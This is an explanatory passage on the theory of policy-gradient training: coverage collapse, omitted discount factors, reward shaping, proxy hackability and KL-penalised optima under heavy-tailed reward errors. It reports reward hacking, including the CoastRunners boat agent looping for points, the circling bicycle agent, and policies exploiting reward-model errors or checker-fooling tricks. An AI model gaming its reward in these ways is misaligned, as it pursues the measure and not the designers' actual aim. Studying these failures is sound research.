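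*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) constructs a similar case for continuous actions, such as the angle of a throw. The reward has two peaks, and the lower one is closer to where the policy starts. A policy with the usual bell-shaped distribution settles on the lower peak, while one that starts spread evenly over all the actions finds the higher peak. But if the best region is very narrow and a fairly good one is very wide, both kinds of policy tend to choose the wide one. The paper also found that most of the standard simulated tasks it examined have a single peak, so this problem may be uncommon in such tasks.

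Chance can also lead training to favour a suboptimal action. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) considers two nearly equal best actions among many much worse ones. Policy gradient quickly makes the bad actions unlikely, before there is enough data to tell the top two apart. Unless the learning rate is very small, noise then pushes the probability of one of the two close to 1. If that is the slightly worse one, recovery can take very long, although each choice of it loses little reward.

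### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can lose the best response even when there is no sampling noise and the response is easy to find at the start. The paper studies *coverage*, or how readily a policy produces the best responses when sampled. For each prompt, it divides one by the probability of a best response, which gives the average number of tries needed to get one. It then averages this number over prompts, so a lower result means better coverage.

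Their construction has one prompt and a small number ε, at most 1/64:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

Coverage starts at 6, so sampling this model 20 times and keeping the highest-scoring response would produce the best one 97% of the time.

The policy has a separate parameter for each response, called its logit, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. REINFORCE with exact gradients changes each logit in proportion to

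$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) is its reward and J is the current expected reward. The factor π(y) causes the trouble. At ε = 0.01, J starts at 0.49. The best response's logit has a gradient of 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085, and the runner-up's has a gradient of 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16. The runner-up is slightly worse but twice as common, so it gains almost twice as fast.

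Probability then moves from the worthless responses to the runner-up, and expected reward rises at every step of this phase. The best response gets rarer because its logit barely moves while the runner-up's keeps growing. Once the worthless responses have almost gone, the best response is only 3ε better than the average, and the gradient on its logit is that difference multiplied by its tiny probability. If ε is 0.01, the learning rate is 0.2, and the best response has fallen to a probability of one in a thousand, with nearly all the rest on the runner-up, doubling that probability would take about 40,000 steps.

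Huang and colleagues prove that this can get exponentially worse as ε shrinks. Let α be the learning rate, at most 1/5. Before the policy can get within ε of the highest reward and stay there, its coverage number must grow to at least e^(1/(4√ε))/7, and the number of steps T satisfies

$$T \ \ge\ \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the best response becomes rarer than one in ten billion, and training needs at least 57 billion steps. At ε = 0.01, the minimum is about one step, so the theorem is informative only for very small ε.

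Getting stuck also loses little reward in this construction. A policy that always gives the runner-up falls short by 3ε, or 0.0003 in the first of those examples. The theorem therefore shows that REINFORCE can fail to earn the last bit of reward, but not that it loses a large part of it. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger gap, in which the two responses earn 1 and 0.8 and the best one starts at 1/16. After a long plateau, REINFORCE reached an expected reward of 0.99 in 7,364 steps, which is slow but not an exponential delay.

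### Why a penalty towards the starting model does not help enough

The theorem also holds with a KL penalty towards the starting model, even though that model gives the best response one time in six. It gives the runner-up twice as often, and the best response's reward is only 3ε higher, so a strong penalty would keep too much probability on the runner-up. To allow a policy within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's weight β can be at most about 2.2ε.

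At ε = 0.01, the largest allowed penalty adds about 0.11 to the effective reward of a best response whose probability has fallen to 0.001. This exceeds the 0.03 gap between the top two responses, but the gradient still multiplies it by that probability. The penalty starts to favour the best response strongly only after the response has become extremely rare.

The penalty may still help somewhat. Without it, the lower bound on the number of steps grows with e^(1/(16ε)) and is about 4 × 10²⁵ at ε = 0.001 and α = 0.2. The lower bound with a penalty is about 700. Because these are lower bounds, they don't show how much faster the penalised version is.

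The theorem covers the usual reverse KL. The forward KL that Liu and colleagues studied would push the best response's logit up in proportion to its probability under the starting model minus its current probability. That push doesn't vanish as the response becomes rare.

The theorem is about REINFORCE, which PPO builds on. The first PPO step on each batch follows the same gradient, so with exact advantages and one plain gradient step per batch, PPO would take the same path as REINFORCE. The theorem does not cover PPO when it takes several steps per batch or when clipping is active. It also does not carry over directly to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger when nearly all responses earn the same reward.

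### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to replace the reference policy repeatedly with the current one. Each round maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty towards the policy at the start of that round. If π_t is that policy and the penalty has weight 1/η, the exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \ \propto\ \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

This is the mirror descent update again, so the probability of the best response never falls. A strong penalty keeps each round's change small, but the changes add up because the reference moves with the policy. After t exact rounds, the shortfall from the highest reward is at most the natural logarithm of the starting coverage number, divided by ηt. With a coverage number of 6 and η = 1, about 1,800 rounds are enough to bring the shortfall down to 0.001.

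Real training can only approximate each round, and errors in one round carry over to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that if these errors are small, the final policy still comes close to the highest reward, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. They apply this result to a stylised PPO without clipping, which is close to the KL-penalty version in the 2017 PPO paper but uses the reverse KL and replaces advantages with raw rewards.

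For this algorithm, getting within ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds of about 1/ε² gradient steps each, or about ε⁻³ steps in total. At ε = 0.001 that is roughly a billion steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is too many to be practical, but far fewer than the 4 × 10²⁵ that REINFORCE needs without a penalty. In the run with rewards of 1 and 0.8, REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520.

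The proof treats a whole response as one action and assumes that the logits and the reward are both linear in the same fixed features. The theory also requires a strong KL penalty and a fairly accurate solution in each round, whereas developers commonly take few steps per batch with little or no penalty. Some developers do reset the reference periodically, as DeepSeek did when training R1.

PPO-Lite adds clipping to this algorithm. If a response becomes much more likely than it was when the batch was collected, its large ratio can dominate the batch average and make it unreliable. Clipping limits how much reward one such response can contribute, so the batch size needed for a reliable estimate depends on the width of the clipping interval, not the size of the ratios. This limits the number of samples for a much wider range of policies, but it does not limit the number of gradient steps when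 clipping is active.

The clipping interval in this result is much wider than PPO's usual one. It runs from 0.14 to 7.4 with the theorem's settings, because it has to leave each round's exact solution unclipped. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping complements the KL penalty but doesn't replace it. It is still unknown whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse.

Another possible remedy is to change the gradient. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each term of the policy gradient according to the action's advantage times its *surprisal*, which is high for rare actions. They prove that their method reaches the best policy when every state has its own parameters. In a limiting version for bandits, the time needed to leave a policy that almost always picks a worse action grows only logarithmically with the rarity of the better action.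 The guarantee does not extend to policies with shared parameters, for which they give a counterexample. In a test with a shared network, however, their method recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

### Dropping part of the discount

The update can point in the wrong direction. The exact gradient of the discounted return gives later rewards less weight in each action's advantage, and also multiplies the term for the action at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, an action after 100 steps should have only 0.37 times the weight of the first. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and TRPO, leave out the factor γ^t. Only one of the eight original papers points this out.

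Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In a version of their example, a robot walks to the bin with probability p and, once there, drops the can in with probability q. Each probability has its own parameter. Without the factor γ^t, the two parts of the update are

$$F_1 = \gamma\,p(1-p)\,q, \qquad F_2 = p\,q(1-q)$$

If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of one smooth function, the derivative of F₁ with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to the first. These derivatives are γp(1 − p)q(1 − q) and p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which differ unless γ = 1. Restoring the factor multiplies F₂ by γ and makes them equal. The mismatch is harmless in this task because the update still raises both probabilities.

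Their worst case is not harmless. A policy has one parameter and chooses action a with the same probability p at every step. The rewards are:

| Step | After action a | After action b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3, depending on the action at step 2 | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing a earns 99 in total, and always choosing b earns −99. With γ = 0, the discounted return is just the first reward, which is +1 for a and −1 for b, so a is better by that measure too.

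At γ = 0, each advantage reflects only the immediate reward. Step 1 pushes the parameter up by 2p(1 − p), and step 2 pushes it down by 4p(1 − p). The net effect is always to lower the parameter, so the policy approaches always choosing b, the worst choice under both measures. The correct gradient gives step 2 zero weight, so the policy approaches always choosing a.

Nota and Thomas note that their theorem does not apply directly to PPO, because the surrogate on a fixed batch does have a gradient. PPO still falls short of the highest reward in this example, because the surrogate gives both steps equal weight and so favours b on every new batch.

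A discount of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher when episodes are long. The shared parameter is realistic for neural networks. Methods that omit the factor still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. Döring and colleagues keep the factor in their convergence proof but regard leaving it out as harmless.

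*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update more favourably, as a biased estimate of the gradient of the undiscounted return. That fits the aim Schulman and colleagues state in their paper on advantage estimation. The error disappears at γ = 1, so it doesn't affect language-model training without a discount. For other tasks, a designer can restore the factor, as the DisPPO variant does according to *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025).

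### An update that settles on a softmax

Turner and Einhorn also object, conversely, that PPO maximises reward too thoroughly. If "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5, PPO keeps raising the logit of "wedding" until "party" has almost no probability. Turner attributes this to a critic whose estimate rises and falls with the latest reward, so that "wedding" looks better than expected after every "party". The same thing happens with an exact critic, though, because the advantage of "wedding" is then 0.5 times the probability of "party", which stays positive as long as "party" has any probability.

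Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares each outcome with the critic's estimate for the action taken instead of its estimate for the state:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

Here s′ is the next state. Once the critic predicts an action's reward correctly, taking that action causes no further updates. Suppose the critic's estimate Q starts at zero and each update moves both the logit and Q by the full error. Each action's logit then rises by exactly its reward, no matter how often the policy takes it. The final policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(r(a)), where π₀ is the starting policy. If π₀ is uniform, this is a *softmax* over the rewards.

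For rewards of 10 and 11, the softmax gives probabilities of 27% and 73%. For "party" and "wedding" it gives 38% and 62%, with an expected reward of 0.81, where the maximum is 1. A policy like this keeps more variety, as Turner hoped, only when the rewards are close together. In another of Turner's examples, the rewards are 10 and 100 and the starting probabilities are 1% and 99%. The first action ends up with a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹, not the 0.02% Turner gives.

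The final policy also depends on the learning rates. If the critic corrects only half of its error each time, the logits rise by twice the rewards. With full corrections, the final policy is the one that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the starting policy. One exact round of the reset method with η = 1 gives the same policy. Repeating such rounds leads to the highest reward, but ACTDE stops after the equivalent of one.

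Turner and Einhorn tested both rules on a prisoner's dilemma in which a tiny transformer plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Defect | −1.76 | −0.74 |

With a discount of 0.5, if the previous move was to cooperate, cooperating forever returns 1.00, defecting forever returns 1.26 and alternating returns 1.49. Alternating is also the best strategy after a defection. Ordinary PPO quickly learned to alternate almost every time, and the results were nearly identical between runs.

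ACTDE did not keep to the best strategy, which was to alternate. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of alternating rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% by the end of 10,000 training epochs. Nor did the policy clearly settle on a softmax over the three strategies' average returns, which would put alternation at about 42%. Turner and Einhorn suspected that the policy was drifting towards an even mix. The results also changed with details such as how the program scaled the advantages.

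The experiment shows that ordinary PPO can find the best strategy and stay with it. But the task has only two moves, and an untrained policy makes both often, so the experiment gives little evidence of how PPO would do on a task where it has to find a rare action. The best strategy also depends on the discount. Without discounting, steady cooperation earns an average of 0.5 per move over a long game, compared with 0.12 for alternating.

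## Reward functions that cannot or should not be maximised

In the tasks above, the reward ranked the outcomes sensibly, and the failure came from training. The reward function can also be the problem, either because it has no best policy or because nobody wants its best policy.

### A maximum that no policy reaches

Suppose a model chooses only between "wedding", for a reward of 1, and "party", for 0.5. With a softmax policy, the probability of "wedding" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the difference between the two logits. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, which is below 1 for every finite θ. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the shortfall from 1 is roughly 1/n after n steps, or about 0.001 after 1,000 steps, and it never reaches zero.

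This task does not meet the condition in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that the available policies include an optimal one. A run in which p approaches 1 also can't keep every action above a fixed minimum probability, as Su and colleagues require. Neither failure matters much, because theorems that guarantee only convergence towards the highest return can still apply, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 once θ exceeds about 17.

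### When waiting always pays more

A second task has no best policy, for a more serious reason. At each step, counted from 0, an agent can wait or stop. Stopping at step t gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/(t + 1), and waiting forever gives 0. The reward is 0.5 for stopping at step 1, 0.9 at step 9, and 0.99 at step 99. Whichever step the agent plans to stop at, stopping later would give a higher reward.

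Suppose the policy stops with the same probability q at every step. Averaging over the possible stopping times gives a return of

$$J(q) = 1 - \frac{q\,\log(1/q)}{1-q}$$

| Probability of stopping, q | Return |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 0.744 |
| 0.01 | 0.953 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0 |

Lowering q always raises the return until q reaches zero, where the return drops from nearly 1 to the lowest possible value. Every improvement therefore brings the policy closer to one of the worst possible policies. A softmax policy never sets q to exactly zero, so in theory its return keeps rising. But an episode lasts about 1/q steps, so training will eventually run out of time before the agent stops.

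Exact policy iteration fails on its first update. Suppose the current policy waits until step 3 and would stop at step 3 or any later step, for a return of 0.75. At each of those steps, waiting once more and then stopping would give a slightly higher return than stopping now, so waiting has a positive advantage. Policy iteration switches to waiting at all of them, so the new policy never stops and its return falls to 0.

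The performance difference lemma does not rule this out, because it assumes that γ is below 1 or that episodes are certain to end, and neither holds in this task. The advantages of waiting are 1/20 at step 3, 1/30 at step 4 and so on, which add up to 0.25, so applying the lemma anyway would give a return of 1. The lemma's proof cancels each state's value against the next, which leaves only the value of the last state. That leftover value vanishes under either assumption, but here it approaches 1.

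A discount restores a best policy. With γ = 0.9, stopping is worth 0.540 at step 2, 0.547 at step 3 and 0.525 at step 4, so it is best to stop at step 3. The best step depends on the discount as much as on the task. With γ = 0.99, steps 9 and 10 tie for best at 0.822.

A time limit also works. If episodes end without reward after 1,000 steps and the policy must use the same q throughout, the best q is about 0.0055, which gives a return of 0.967.

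### A reward that never varies

If every episode earns the same total reward, every policy is optimal. All the advantages are zero, so the gradient is also zero and PPO has nothing to learn. The convergence theorems still hold, since this violates none of their assumptions, but they don't determine which policy training ends with.

A real program may still change the policy. Until the critic has learned the constant, its errors produce non-zero advantage estimates. Many programs also rescale each batch of advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which can turn tiny errors into full-sized updates. An entropy bonus, if used, pushes the policy towards choosing all actions equally often.

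Even a constant reward per step gives the agent something to maximise if the policy affects how long an episode lasts. A reward of +1 per step favours longer episodes, and −1 per step favours shorter ones.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often add rewards for progress because the final goal is too hard to reach by chance. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, an older algorithm that learns action values, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

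Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example. A cyclist moves along a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move to the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move along the row towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so riding forward and back gives a total of 1. Without a discount, the cyclist can repeat this forever and collect more reward than any trip to the goal would give.

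A low enough discount factor can hide the mistake. With γ = 0.99, riding back and forth from the first position is worth about 51, less than the 103 or so for going straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, riding back and forth is worth about 501, and going straight to the goal is worth about 106.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

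The agent scored above human level, so it did well on the reward it was given, but it may not have found the highest possible score. DeepMind (2020) classes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That classification fits if finishing the race is the underlying reward. But the score was the agent's only reward, so the case is also an example of choosing the wrong reward.

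### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without a discount, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses 3. Riding forward and back then costs 2, as it did before shaping.

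The proof is short. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless episode with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed limits. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

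The argument holds from any state, so this kind of shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) and doesn't change the advantage. With exact advantages, PPO would therefore make the same updates with or without it.

Shaping can still help by making the critic's task easier. With shaping, the critic's error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). A critic that predicts V + Φ would have the same error without shaping, so a good potential starts the critic closer to the correct values. Similarly, Wiewiora (2011) proves that for algorithms that learn action values, starting the estimates at the potential leads to the same updates as adding the shaping reward. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which would make the best achievable value zero in every state.

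For undiscounted tasks, Klassen's slides add the condition that every policy must eventually end the episode. The stopping task shows why this condition is needed. Suppose the potential is 1 − 1/(t + 1) at step t and zero once the agent has stopped. If the agent stops, its shaping rewards add up to zero. If it never stops, their total approaches 1, so waiting forever becomes the best policy in the shaped task, although it earns no reward in the original.

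Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of shaping is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Even so, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards that lack the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Potential-based shaping assumes that the designer already has the right reward, but often the designer has only a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such switch exists, improving the proxy return never lowers the true return, whichever algorithm is used.

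In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean and earns a reward for each one:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never means a lower true one |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms is always truly better |
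| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

These answers assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If it can choose rooms at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which gives a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy return rises to 0.6 and the true return falls to 0.6.

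Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any set of action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal return lie on flat surfaces in the space of these frequencies. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some small change in the policy increases its return under one reward and decreases it under the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

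The theorem does not strictly cover large language models. These models have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so they can't adjust their probabilities independently in every state, and some of the small changes that the proof uses may be unavailable. Skalse and colleagues largely leave open what happens when the set of policies is restricted in this way but still infinite.

For finite sets of policies, they state that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. The original statement fails for two policies with unequal true returns, because a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or give them the same return, and none of these is a useful simplification.

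"Hackable" means only that a harmful change exists. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts behaviour that training would almost never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. A policy that improves the true return by less than it could have does not count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

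### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Sometimes even a perfectly informed designer has no suitable reward. The standard theory uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, where any direction will do and the state is just the agent's position.

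For example, an agent might pass through two states and have to choose a different action in each, either a then b or b then a. If a Markov reward makes both plans optimal, then a and b are both optimal in each state, so choosing a twice or b twice is also optimal. No Markov reward can therefore make the two acceptable plans the only optimal ones.

Abel and colleagues also give a way to check whether a reward function can express a given task. Each policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the requirement that good policies beat bad ones becomes a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming can then efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They tried this on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets are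 probably less orderly than the tasks people care about, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

Adding memory to the state often solves this problem. If the state includes the agent's last direction, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the grid task. Language models already have this kind of memory, because their state is all the text so far. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further difficulties with tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk or what the agent *could* do.

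Memory does not help with a task that requires randomness. Suppose a model should answer "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. If both answers earn the same reward, every mixture has the same expected reward, and if one earns more, the best policy always gives that one. Something beyond expected reward is needed to single out the even mixture, and a KL penalty can do this.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

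Language-model training often maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight β. The solution has the same form as one exact round of the reset method. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the derivation step by step. It starts by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

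$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π, and its divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference gives "wedding" a probability of 0.1 and "party" 0.9, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The optimum multiplies the odds of "wedding" by e^(0.5/β), which is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1:

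| Policy | Probability of "wedding" | Expected reward | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.155 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 0.943 | 0.97 | −0.99 | 0.78 |
| Always "wedding" | 1 | 1 | −1.30 | 0.77 |

Maximum reward is therefore not the stated aim. At β = 1, a policy that always earns the highest reward scores much lower on this objective than the untrained reference. A smaller β brings the optimum closer to maximum reward, but for any β above zero, the optimal policy still gives "party" some probability.

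If two responses earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the proportions the reference gave them. For example, if "heads" and "tails" earn the same reward and the reference produces them equally often, the optimum does too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior belief and e^(r/β) as evidence that updates it. On this view, the target of training is a distribution over responses rather than a single best one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic checker, but that PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective from which it is derived.

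### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The KL penalty is used partly because reward models make mistakes, which are likely to be worse on text unlike the reference policy's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail to protect against these mistakes. They split the proxy reward into the response's true usefulness and an error. Whether the penalty works depends heavily on how rare extreme errors are under the reference policy.

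A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, and a new policy makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time instead of one time in a billion. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average reward rises by about the same amount, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. With ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL penalty. It is then so close to the reference that its responses are hardly any more useful, provided usefulness is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

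With a light tail, the same method needs a large divergence to gain much reward. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), making errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time raises both average reward and divergence by about 10. Making errors above a million happen once in 100,000 responses has about the same effect, so using rarer and larger errors does not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain in reward.

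When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no upper limit, so there is again no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think training is less likely to find the useless policies with low divergence than to increase both reward and divergence without limit, in which case usefulness might grow too.

They also prove that weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy as useful as one likes, provided that usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed and usefulness has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the exponential in the optimum splits into a factor for usefulness and a factor for error, so the error does not affect how useful the policy is. For instance, if both are normally distributed with variance 1, a penalty of β = 0.1 raises the average of each by 10.

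"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined whether scores are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The scores of 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring inputs found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large divergence. Producing the best input 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

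The penalty can be insufficient even when errors have light tails, because real errors probably depend on usefulness. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which usefulness follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for responses whose usefulness is within 1 of the average, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of usefulness, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from these middling responses when they have large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the over-optimisation that researchers have measured in reward models to this kind of dependence.

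Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, and a reward that only marks answers right or wrong is already limited in this way. With such a reward, the KL-penalised optimum for a prompt raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If 1% of the accepted answers fooled the checker before training, 1% would still do so at the optimum. This guarantee holds only if the policy reaches the optimum. In the coverage example, gradient training favoured whichever good response was already common, and it could likewise favour a common trick over rarer correct answers. Limiting the reward can also distort the task. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward ignored their size.

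Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. They use the *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1, which weights large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken under the new policy. For the two policies with rare errors described above, it is 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty.

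Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in expected reward, for a family of heavy tails that thin out faster than 1/t³. For α = 2, a similar limit holds whenever the variance is finite, as it is in the 1/t³ example. The best policy at α = 2 multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold. An extreme reward therefore raises a response's weight linearly rather than exponentially.

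Experiments tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a stronger one stood in for true quality. Ordinary reward models appear to be light-tailed, so the experiments created heavy tails artificially by raising the magnitude of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. A higher training reward did not reliably mean higher quality under the KL penalty, but the two rose together more consistently under higher-order Rényi penalties.

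The test shows that the failure can occur in a real training program, but not that it occurs with ordinary reward models. It also used β = 1 for every order α. The Rényi divergence between two policies never decreases as α rises, so higher orders penalised any given change in policy at least as much as lower orders did. Some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty, which a larger β on the KL penalty could also provide.

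## Controlled experiments on simulated tasks

The proofs do not show which parts of PPO matter in practice. To find out, researchers change one part, train many policies and compare their returns. Most use Atari games or MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include controlling a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d and a Humanoid. The reward in these tasks is mostly for moving forward without falling.

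### Code-level details and clipping

PPO scored higher than TRPO in the 2017 tests, but clipping was not the only change that could explain the difference. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* found nine others in OpenAI's PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They include rescaling the rewards and observations, choosing the network's initial weights in a particular way, and lowering the learning rate during training.

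The study tested both algorithms with and without these details, and also PPO without its clip. Each average return comes from at least 80 trained policies:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
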